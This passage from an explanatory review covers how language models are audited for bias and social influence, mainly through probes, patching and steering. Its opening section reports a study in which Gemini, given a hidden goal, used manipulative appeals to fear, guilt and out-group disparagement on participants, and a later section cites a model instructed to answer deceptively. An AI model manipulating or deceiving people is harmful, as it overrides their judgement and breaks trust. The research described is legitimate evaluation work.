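Both experiments cover rank and deference. Testing for coercion, the third part of dominance, requires scenarios in which a model has the means to threaten someone, like the blackmail scenarios that prompted Sornette and colleagues' argument.

### Whether models manipulate people

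The best controlled evidence on manipulation comes from Akbulut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, who tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on just over 10,000 people.

Participants first gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them, the comparison group, then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving their opinion in one direction. In one version the researchers told Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and faced choices with apparent consequences, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for a donation.

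In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues when it had instructions to manipulate. Without those instructions, 8.8% still did. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparaging an out-group.

Gemini's effect on people depended on the topic. On policy, both versions changed opinions and won petition signatures more often than the cards did. On investments, both were better than the cards at reversing opinions and getting people to stake money. On supplements, Gemini was much less effective, and the version not instructed to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every measure.

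Gemini's advantage over the cards shows only that a conversation persuades better than a leaflet, not that Gemini manipulated people. Comparing the two versions of Gemini is more informative. On policy, the version told to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies but produced no detectable extra change in opinion or behaviour. It did strengthen more opinions about investments and reverse more preferences about supplements. Those results are the study's best signs that manipulation itself worked, but the researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so which techniques were responsible is unknown.

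Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, while disparaging an out-group was correlated with more. This doesn't establish that the tactics caused the difference, since a model may well appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

Google DeepMind (2026) fairly describes the work as a simulation of misuse. The study shows what Gemini 3 Pro can do with a hidden goal that someone else gave it. It doesn't measure how often the model would manipulate people in ordinary use. Researchers have also tested deception in games. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on 16,000 people who had an incentive to keep information from a conversational partner if it was an AI. The models were better than humans at getting the information. This is a demanding test of skill at deception, but the game's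 rules encourage players to deceive.

### Untested inputs, wording and hidden differences

Even if the hiring audit had found no disagreements in 1,000 pairs, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass such a test about one time in 20. In a million applications, that would be 3,000 decisions that depended on a name. This limit holds only for applications like the ones the auditor wrote, and not for applications in another language, with a photograph, or from an applicant who mentions a mosque.

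Small changes to a prompt's wording can affect a model's behaviour as much as the people the prompt describes. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 to show no effect of authority, persuasion fell below 2% for speakers of both ranks. A behavioural result therefore applies to the combination of a model and its instructions.

A model can also treat two inputs differently without changing its answer. Kondapally and colleagues found cases in which Llama gave both versions of a tweet the same score for intelligence, but with different probabilities. A test that counts only changed answers would miss this difference, yet a slightly different prompt might be enough to make the scores differ.

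Most importantly, different mechanisms can produce the same answers. One model might have no association between race and crime, while another might have a strong one but have learned to answer carefully whenever the word "Black" appears. Both would pass a test that names race, but they might respond differently to an applicant who sounds Black but is never described as Black. An auditor could keep writing prompts to try to find such a case, or could look for the association in the model's activations.

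## Reading a concept from activations and ruling out chance

Auditors looking for an association that a model's answers don't reveal usually start with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. A probe is easy to fit, but it is harder to work out what a successful one has found, because it can succeed for reasons that have little to do with bias.

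### Word vectors

The method grew out of work on older language software, which gave each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. In the study by Aylin Caliskan that Banaji described, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test to such vectors. They replaced reaction times with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) gives their score for a word w and two sets of words, such as pleasant words A and unpleasant words B:

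s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If "daisy" had an average similarity of 0.30 to the pleasant words and 0.10 to the unpleasant ones, its score would be 0.20. To compare two groups of words, the researchers took the difference between their average scores and divided it by the standard deviation of the scores. The result cannot exceed 2. It was 1.50 for flowers against insects, and 1.41 for European American against African American names. They also tried the names from a hiring experiment in which résumés with white names had drawn 50% more interview offers than identical ones with Black names. The white names were again closer to the pleasant words.

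These vectors give "nurse" the same numbers in every sentence, so they cannot show how a model represents a particular nurse. A transformer computes new activations for each occurrence of a word, and a probe uses those activations.

### From examples to a direction

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish threats from ordinary requests. She collects messages of both kinds that are otherwise as similar as possible. She runs each one through the model and saves the residual stream at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. The simplest probe is the difference of means, which also gave the gender direction in the toy model of nurses and engineers:

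d = mean activation over threats − mean activation over requests

As before, a new activation h scores d · h, with the cut-off halfway between the groups' average scores. A logistic probe instead learns a list of weights w and a constant b:

P(threat | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Software adjusts w and b to reduce the average of −log P(correct label), the same kind of penalty used to train the language model. The language model's weights don't change.

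For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers. Three threats have the activations (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5), and three requests have (0, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5). The averages are (4, 3) and (2, 3), so d = (2, 0), and the second number doesn't affect the score. The threats score 4, 8 and 12, the requests score 0, 4 and 8, and the cut-off is 6, so this probe gets one threat and one request wrong. A logistic probe with w = (2, −2) and b = 0 gives every threat a probability of 0.88 and every request 0.12, so it gets all six right. Perhaps longer messages raise both numbers, and subtracting the second from the first corrects for length.

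The logistic probe's flexibility can also mislead auditors. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and when each activation has more numbers than there are examples, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels perfectly, even ones chosen by coin toss. Auditors therefore have to test the probe on new examples. They often report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen request. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

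### Impressions of the user

*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested whether activations contain something like a first impression of the person writing. It used a psychological scheme in which people judge others mainly by warmth (good intentions) and competence (the ability to act on them). When asked directly to call its user warm or cold, a model matched the user's intended character only 48 to 52% of the time, because it strongly favoured the flattering answer.

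Three small open models each wrote about 275,000 messages from imaginary users with traits such as "friendly and meticulous". Four annotators judged a sample and mostly agreed with the intended traits. Deas and McKeown fed the messages back into the models and trained linear probes on the activations. The best probes had F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, of 75 to 90 out of 100 for warmth and 75 to 85 for competence. In most layers, the probes did better than a classifier that only counted words.

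Across 2,000 messages from real users, replies were rated better when the warmth and competence readings were higher, and they hedged more when the competence reading was low. For Llama 3.1 8B, an increase in the competence reading from 0 to 1 corresponded to about 70% fewer hedging words, after adjusting for message and reply length. Texts in African American English scored much lower on competence, and slightly lower on warmth, than matched texts in standard English.

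These probes pass the detection test, but it is less clear what the competence probe detects. One message from a "caring, unintelligent" user read "i dont no alot bout computors", and low-competence messages were generally more informal. The probe may have learned to detect casual spelling. If so, it would give low scores to text written in a dialect even if the model held no stereotype about that dialect's speakers. The scheme also counts "dominating" as a sign of competence, so it cannot separate dominance from prestige.

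The link to real replies is some evidence of prediction. However, the analysis adjusted only for length, and a muddled question tends to get a worse answer regardless of the impression its writer makes. Deas and McKeown did not test for causation.

### Persuasion in conversations

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) fitted logistic probes to Llama 3.2 3B, using about 100 artificial conversations for each class. They then tested them on very different conversations, in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity.

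The probe for success worked best at turns 8 to 12, when people typically said whether they would donate. Later pleasantries made it less accurate. In one conversation, its score fell sharply when the person refused, then rose again at "Have a nice day!" The probe therefore seems to track friendliness as well as persuasion. GPT-4.1 wrote extra unsuccessful conversations to balance the test data, so the two classes may differ partly in who wrote them.

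Another probe sorted the persuader's strategy into appeals to logic, emotion or credibility. Human and GPT-4 labels for these strategies agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.33 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so Jaipersaud and colleagues used GPT-4.1-nano's labels as the reference. The probe's mix of strategies came closer to the mix in those labels than Llama's own answers did, but both models could still be wrong. In identifying the personality of the person being persuaded, the probes did slightly better than direct questioning on extraversion and worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness.

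The success probe passes the test for detection, with the reservation about GPT-4.1's conversations. The evidence for meaning is weak for the strategy probe and inconsistent for the personality probes. The success probe hardly counts as prediction, since it worked best once people had revealed their decision, and the study did not test cause. Llama was also processing conversations it had not taken part in, so the results concern how a model represents persuasion in text, including honest persuasion. They don't show that a probe could catch a model manipulating someone.

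### Personality traits in people's ratings and in a model

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about meaning because it compares a model with an outside standard. Internet volunteers had given 77 million ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Geng and colleagues used these ratings to calculate how strongly each pair of traits goes together in people's judgements.

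They then had Qwen 2.5 7B respond to everyday scenarios in character, for example as someone cunning and as someone with the opposite trait. For each of 385 scales, the difference between the average activations for the two opposing characters gave a direction. The correlations between these directions closely matched the correlations between traits in the human ratings, with an overall agreement of 0.77, or 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms. The model's main axis ran roughly from ignorant to knowledgeable and accounted for 37% of the variation, while the next ran from cold to warm and accounted for 22%. Psychologists had found the same two axes in people's judgements in 1968.

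The directions also worked, to a degree, on new text. Geng and colleagues scored lines spoken by 256 characters they had not used before, and the median correlation with human ratings was 0.33. The errors are some evidence that Qwen was not simply recognising famous characters from their lines. For example, the lawyer Denny Crane talks confidently and scored as focused and precise, although people who know the character rate him as absent-minded.

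The study passes the detection test and gives more evidence about meaning than the other two. However, it predicts human ratings rather than Qwen's behavior, and Geng and colleagues state that they did not test whether the model uses this structure.

### Random labels and other controls

A probe may score well because the activations represent a concept, or because the probe has enough freedom to memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell the difference. Their real task was to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from an older language model called ELMo. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on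 the control task:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The more complex probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but learned random labels almost as well, so we can infer little about ELMo from its accuracy. An auditor who probes for race in first names could run a similar check by sorting the names into two random groups. If the probe learns those groups nearly as well as the real ones, it is probably memorising individual names, such as Emily and Lakisha.

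Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked unselective by this measure but highly selective on other tests. How the labels are shuffled also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines steps in a model's reasoning, where a probe could score well from a step's position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among steps at the same position, and the probes' AUC was still 0.26 to 0.28 higher on average with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The equivalent in a bias audit would be shuffling labels only within each occupation.

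Another check is to predict the label from the text alone with a simple classifier. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this using short sequences of characters. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the auditor has little evidence that the model represents anything beyond the wording.

The test sentences also need to cover different topics from the training sentences. If a probe trains on "She is a doctor" and "He is a lawyer", a test on "He is a doctor" is too easy. Hai and Li (2026) prevented this in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* by keeping all versions of a sentence in the same split of the data. A stricter test would be to train the probe on occupations and test it on hobbies.

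### When a probe finds nothing

Hai and Li also explain why a failed probe doesn't prove that a model is unbiased. They describe an auditor whose gender probe has an AUC of 1.0 on pairs like "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", but 0.70 on realistic text in which seven out of ten sentences don't mention gender.

Most of the drop occurs because many sentences don't mention gender. If the auditor draws one sentence from each class, there is a 49% chance that neither mentions gender, and then even the best possible probe can only guess. If the probe ranks all other pairs correctly, its AUC is 0.51 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. If only one sentence in 20 mentioned gender, the same calculation would give 0.55. With 100 test sentences of this kind, chance moves the AUC by about 0.06 in either direction, so a model with perfect information about gender could easily appear to have none. The auditor would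 need roughly 900 sentences for an 80% chance of detecting that information. With fewer, Hai and Li recommend calling the audit "underpowered" rather than calling the model "unbiased".

The perfect score shows that the activations distinguish "he" from "she", as those of any useful language model must, but it isn't evidence of a stereotype about doctors.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested a great many small regions without allowing for chance matches.

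Probing carries the same risk. Looking for 20 traits in 32 layers takes 640 tests, so about 32 false alarms would be expected by chance at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below about 0.00008. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. Hai and Li apply both corrections.

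*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this correction isn't enough. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT model with random weights. A probe could still predict whether a review was positive more accurately than guessing. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so words like "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn which is which.

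The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained model with many untrained copies. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 untrained copies match or beat the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. This comparison changed several results. Every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the untrained copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The third test used Pythia 160M, a small open model, to predict the coordinates of places from their names. Here the researchers kept the model's initial word vectors and randomised only the later layers. The word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the trained layers improved on the randomised ones.

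The sentiment result shows that an untrained network can also beat chance, so beating chance is a poor standard for claiming that a model learned something from its training text. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the comparison may have lacked the statistical power to detect a modest difference, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

The same comparison would help interpret Geng and colleagues' study. Descriptions of kind and friendly behaviour share many words, so the two traits might have similar directions even in an untrained network. Running the same role-play replies through an untrained copy of Qwen would show how much of the 0.77 agreement comes from wording.

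### Explanations as statistical estimates

Probes are one of several standard methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar results for others, including sparse autoencoders and searches for the parts of a network that carry out a task. It proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure its errors. They would then look for the explanation with the smallest average error, report how uncertain it is, and compare it with results from randomised networks.

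Deas and McKeown's competence probe uses linear directions in the model's activations to predict which traits the model was told to give an imaginary user. A good score is therefore not yet evidence that the model forms an impression that affects real users.

The paper answers the objection that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics, by arguing that many of the improvements so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This seems right for probes. The paper's formal framework is less essential, and the paper accepts that researchers need not write it out and that it doesn't suit exploratory work. The framework also allows researchers to choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, provided they disclose the choice. An auditor would get much of the practical benefit just from adding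 error bars and comparisons with untrained networks.

### When several explanations fit equally well

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and better statistics cannot solve it. An explanation is non-identifiable when the evidence fits it and rival explanations equally well, and collecting more of the same evidence wouldn't help distinguish them.

In the earlier example, the weights (2, −2) separate the six messages perfectly into threats and requests, but so do the weights (3, −2) with a cut-off of 3. One probe classifies a new message with the activation (8, 9) as a request, and the other classifies it as a threat. The auditor could settle this case by reading the message. But if threats in her data are always rude, more examples like these won't show whether a probe detects coercion or rudeness. She would need polite threats and rude requests.

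Explanations of how a network reaches its decisions have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms could fit the same network.

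*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal case that can be restated as a hiring decision. Suppose a model has two internal units, A and B, that both switch on when an applicant has a woman's name, and it rejects the applicant if either is on. One auditor switches off B, sees that the model still rejects women, and concludes that A is responsible. Another switches off A and concludes that B is. Each explanation accounts for every decision, and they are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help.

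The auditors can resolve this by forcing A on for a man. The model then rejects him, which rules out the explanation based on B alone. Forcing B on likewise rules out the explanation based on A alone, so both units must matter. The auditors know which units to force in this example, but finding the right ones in a large network, where backup routes may operate only in some contexts, is still an open problem.

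## Changing activations to see whether a concept drives decisions

To test whether a model uses a concept that a probe can read, researchers change the model's activations, as the auditors did in the hiring example. The two main methods are patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another run, and steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations.

### Patching

*Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied patching to gender bias. It used mediation analysis, a method from causal statistics that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may help patients directly, but it may also give them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may affect their recovery too. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the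 aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated a change to the prompt as the drug and a part of the model as the aspirin.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), a longer account of the same work, gives an example. After "The nurse said that", the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

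To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, the researchers run the sentence about the man and save the neuron's activation at "man". They then run the sentence about the nurse, but replace the neuron's activation at "nurse" with the saved one. If the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.21, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. To measure the direct effect, they run the sentence about the man while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse".

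Vig and colleagues tested the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 2,873 sentences about 169 professions. Patching 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them, and most of these neurons were in the word vectors and the first layer. A second experiment examined attention heads, which move information between positions. It used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which a stereotyped model is more likely to continue with "was caring" than with "was screaming". Ten of the 144 heads had as much effect as all of them together, and the most important heads were in the middle layers.

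The average total effect for the professions was 112 in the trained model and 0.1 in a copy with random weights, which supports these results. It is less clear what the neurons represent. Any competent model should expect "he" after "The man said that", so a model with no stereotype about nurses, whose ratio for the nurse sentence was 1, would still have a total effect of 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1. The neurons may therefore represent a person's gender in general, whether the sentence states it or the model infers it from a job.

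Researchers can also patch activations from one model into another. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) studied the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more readily when it is harmful than when it is helpful. Three open models rated 80 scenarios from 0 to 10. The original versions showed little of this asymmetry, but the finetuned versions showed it clearly. Copying the original model's residual stream into the finetuned model at a single critical layer was enough to remove the asymmetry.

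The residual stream at any layer contains what all the earlier layers have added, so the patched model is in effect the original model up to that layer and the further-trained model after it. The experiment shows that the later layers don't produce the asymmetry without the changes that further training made to the earlier ones, but it doesn't trace the bias to a single layer.

### Steering

Steering replaces an activation h with

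h' = h + αv

where v is a direction, often a difference of means like those used for probes, and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

In the earlier toy model, the gender direction was (2, −2, 0) and the activation at "nurse" was (4, 1, 5). With α = −1.5, steering gives (4, 1, 5) − (3, −3, 0) = (1, 4, 5). This moves "nurse" to the male side, but the result is also the activation at "engineer". If the model's answer changed, the auditor could not tell whether she had changed the person's gender or their job.

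With α = −10, the result is (−16, 21, 5), which is unlike any activation in the example. The later layers were never trained to handle such values, so the output might change for reasons unrelated to gender. Patching is less prone to this problem because the copied values come from a real run. A steering experiment therefore needs to compare the vector with others of the same length and check that the model still produces sensible output.

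### Concepts that are readable but have little effect

A probe may detect a concept almost perfectly even when that concept has only a modest influence on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. A probe on the model's activations separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

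The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of learned components called features. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe, and also by how much a small change in each one shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. The researchers then removed parts of the activations and counted how many answers flipped.

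| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its alignment multiplied by its activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 2 contributes 0.6.

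The paper's title overstates its results. The probe's direction did affect the model's answers, and 16 well-chosen features had almost the same effect as the whole direction. But removing the direction left 82% of the answers unchanged, although other routes through the network may have compensated. It would be a mistake to infer the causes of an answer from the probe's weights alone.

Removing features also didn't make the model honest. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment covers one layer of one model and concerns truth rather than prejudice.

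### Race in mortgage decisions

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England looked for the opposite case, in which a model's decisions appear fair but its activations contain information about race that could change them. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The software let Gemma 3 12B answer only with the token A for approval or B for denial.

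Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It approved only the white applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black applicant in 10. McNemar's test gives (12 − 10)²/22 = 0.18, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The names changed some decisions, but not consistently in favour of either group.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token, where the model gives its answer. At each layer they subtracted the white applicant's activation from the Black applicant's and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of the averaged vector grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and finally suppresses.

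The vector was about 1% of the activations' size both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Most of the later growth therefore seems to reflect larger activations in general. The final drop may be because Gemma rescales its activations just before it produces an answer.

The steering experiment used 100 of the pairs and strengths up to α = 40. Before steering, Gemma approved 32 of the white applicants and 31 of the Black applicants. Adding the vector in layers 18 to 24 changed nearly all of the white applicants' 32 approvals to denials. The last column of the table shows the results expected if the vector simply lowered an applicant's approval score and its reverse raised it.

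| Applicants | Steered towards | Decisions that flipped | Expected from a simple change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, approved | Black names | nearly all | flips |
| Black, approved | white names | few | no flips |
| White, denied | Black names | few | no flips |
| Black, denied | white names | few | flips |

Tripathy and Buckmann call the effect asymmetric and see it as a directional bias that tests of outputs can't reveal. But a symmetric effect would also produce two of the three rows with few flips, because an approved applicant whose score rises is still approved. Only the last row is surprising. It may reflect a directional bias, but it may also be that the denied applicants, who made up more than two thirds of the sample, were further from the cut-off.

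Results from the other models are inconclusive. Qwen2.5 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also made even-handed decisions, but steering was most effective at flipping its decisions about Black applicants. If the asymmetry came from prejudice in human writing, we might expect it to have the same direction in both models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced no reliable flips. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half, a sign that the model was no longer following its instructions.

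Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma to look for features that represent race. They ranked features by how much their activity differed between white and Black names, after adjusting for the financial details, but the top features had no evident connection to race. They suggest that information about race may be spread over many features, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 features was too small. Alternatively, the vector may combine several things that differ between the two sets of names, such as associations with class or region, in which case it could affect decisions without representing race specifically.

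In further experiments, Tripathy and Buckmann found that changes to the instructions or a little extra training could make Gemma disadvantage applicants with Black names.

### The size of the push

The vector is the average difference between a Black applicant's activation and that of an otherwise identical white applicant. Steering with α = 1 therefore imitates changing the applicant's name, which made almost no difference overall in the paired test. Steering with α = 40 adds 40 times the average difference between activations, a change about 40% of the size of the activation.

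For example, suppose Gemma's score for approving an applicant is 2 points higher than its score for denial, and each unit of α reduces this lead by 0.05. Steering with α = 40 removes the lead. An ordinary change of name reduces the lead by only 0.05, so it would change the decision only for applicants who were already almost exactly on the borderline. Strong steering can therefore reverse nearly all decisions even if the concept has a negligible effect in real use.

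Some evidence suggests that the size of the change to the activations doesn't alone explain the denials. Subtracting the vector changes the activations exactly as much as adding it, but the paper seems to report that subtracting it turned few approvals of Black applicants into denials. This is uncertain because the text describes these applicants as ones Gemma had denied.

The study's placebo test is less informative. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group, and the resulting vectors flipped far fewer decisions. However, these vectors were also much shorter, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling them to equal length. With the same α, a shorter vector changes the activations less. The placebo test does suggest that the difference between Black and white names is more consistent than the differences within each group. To show that the direction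 of the Black-white vector matters, the researchers would need to compare it with placebo and random vectors of the same length.

The same problem affects a test of the later layers. Steering at those layers had little effect, so Tripathy and Buckmann took vectors from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at α = 10. They conclude that the late signal is still relevant to decisions and that the model has learned to ignore it. But the late vectors were much longer than layer 24's own, and the paper again reports no rescaling.

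The model may also be insensitive in its later layers because it has already made the decision by then. Steering with a vector for credit score would help distinguish these explanations. If that vector also stopped working after layer 24, the insensitivity would not be specific to race.

### Whether a steerable model is biased

A model is not necessarily biased just because changing its representation of race changes its decisions. Gemma must represent something about names to process them, and it must be able to deny a mortgage. A large enough change to its activations along almost any direction might affect its mortgage decisions. An auditor who counted every such effect as bias could probably also find bias based on the applicant's favourite sport.

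However, a race-related direction that affects decisions could matter in practice. A name is a weak cue, but a real application might also include an address, a work history and a letter written in dialect, which together could move the activations further. The useful test is to steer the activations only as far as real text moves them and see whether decisions change.

### A steering audit of four decision tasks

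Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tried to keep the push within that range. They first remove whatever an activation already contains along the chosen direction, then add a measured amount:

h' = h − ρu + λv

Here u is the unit-length direction, ρ is how far the activation already lies along u compared with neutral text, and v is the same direction rescaled. The researchers used a separate set of sentences to choose the scale, so that values of λ from −1 to 1 cover the range of gender or race signals the model shows. The bias score is the slope of a line fitted to the model's outputs against λ. If the average probability of a "bad credit" verdict falls from 45% at λ = −1, the male end, to 40% at 0 and 35% at 1, the score is −5 percentage points.

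The audit tested open models with seven or eight billion parameters on criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. In admissions and medicine, steering and ordinary black-box tests both found little bias in most models. Their results differed more for credit and trials. The next table shows the credit results in percentage points. A negative score means the model predicted bad credit less often for women.

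| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

Stating that an applicant was female instead of male made little difference to Llama's decisions. This can be consistent with the steering score, which measures the change per unit of λ. If the stated gender moved Llama's activations by only 0.14 units, the steering score would predict a gap of about 0.7 points, roughly what the black-box test found.

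The names provide a better check. Cyberey and colleagues replaced the applicants' stated gender with names that Americans give almost exclusively to girls or to boys. For three of the four models, the gap moved much closer to the steering score. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, it also changed sign, as steering had predicted. This is some of the better evidence that an internal measurement can predict behaviour that a standard test misses. But the match depends on the choice of names. When the researchers included names for which up to 10% of bearers are of the other gender, Llama's gap shrank to −1.26.

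They also checked whether steering disturbed other information by calculating the share of the variation in the model's verdicts that each financial variable explained by itself. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the vector represents only gender, because a vector that raised every applicant's score by the same amount would leave the shares unchanged whatever it represented.

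### Conflicting results on race

The results for criminal trials are harder to interpret. The models read a defendant's statement, in either African American English or standard English, and chose whether to convict. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal text, the conviction rate was 2.9 points higher for the African American English statements, and the steering score was 19.7 points in the same direction. But when the prompt named the defendant's race, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones. The three general-purpose models also convicted defendants described as Black 6 to 14 points less often, while their steering scores were in the opposite direction.

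Black-box tests therefore did find large racial effects, but in the opposite direction. Cyberey and colleagues take the conflict between the two black-box tests as a sign that such tests are unreliable. But both could be accurate, which would fit the contrast Hofmann and colleagues found between stated race and dialect. A single steering score can't describe how a model reacts to both.

The race vector came from texts in the two dialects, so it may partly represent informal writing. When the researchers built another vector from texts about racial identity, Saul's score fell from 19.7 to 4.6, although the new vector also came from a different layer. The other three models' scores changed little. The steering experiments showed that decisions depend on something associated with race, but how Saul would treat a particular Black defendant depends on how the prompt conveys the defendant's race.

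### Tracing "us versus them" bias through a network

Steering changes a whole direction at once and doesn't show which parts of the network use it. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, tried to trace a bias through individual connections. They gave four older models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B, prompts about 165 identities, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and the same prompts with "They" instead of "We". They scored each model by the probability of pleasant next words minus that of unpleasant ones.

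Llama 3 has more than 540,000 connections between components in this analysis, too many to patch one at a time, so Prama and colleagues estimated the effect of patching each one. They took the difference in a connection's signal between a normal prompt and one with the identity replaced by "abc", then multiplied it by how much the bias score changes per unit of signal. If the signal differed by 0.5 and the score rose by 0.2 per unit, the estimate would be 0.1.

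The researchers call the bias localised because a small fraction of connections accounts for most of the total estimated effect. Actual patching gave weaker results. Patching the top 1% of connections reduced the bias score by 3% in GPT-2 Small and 36% in Llama 3, while patching random connections reduced it by 2% and 10%. When the researchers kept only the top 30 connections, scores for "we" prompts differed from those of the full models by 61 to 86%. The top connections matter more than random ones, but they don't produce most of the behaviour.

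By the paper's formula, higher scores mean more pleasant continuations, yet all four models scored higher for "they" than for "we". Llama 3, for example, scored 0.267 for "they" and 0.233 for "we". The expected preference for "we" appeared when the models wrote 30 more tokens, but the researchers used the next-word score to locate the connections, so they may have found connections that affect pleasant wording in general.

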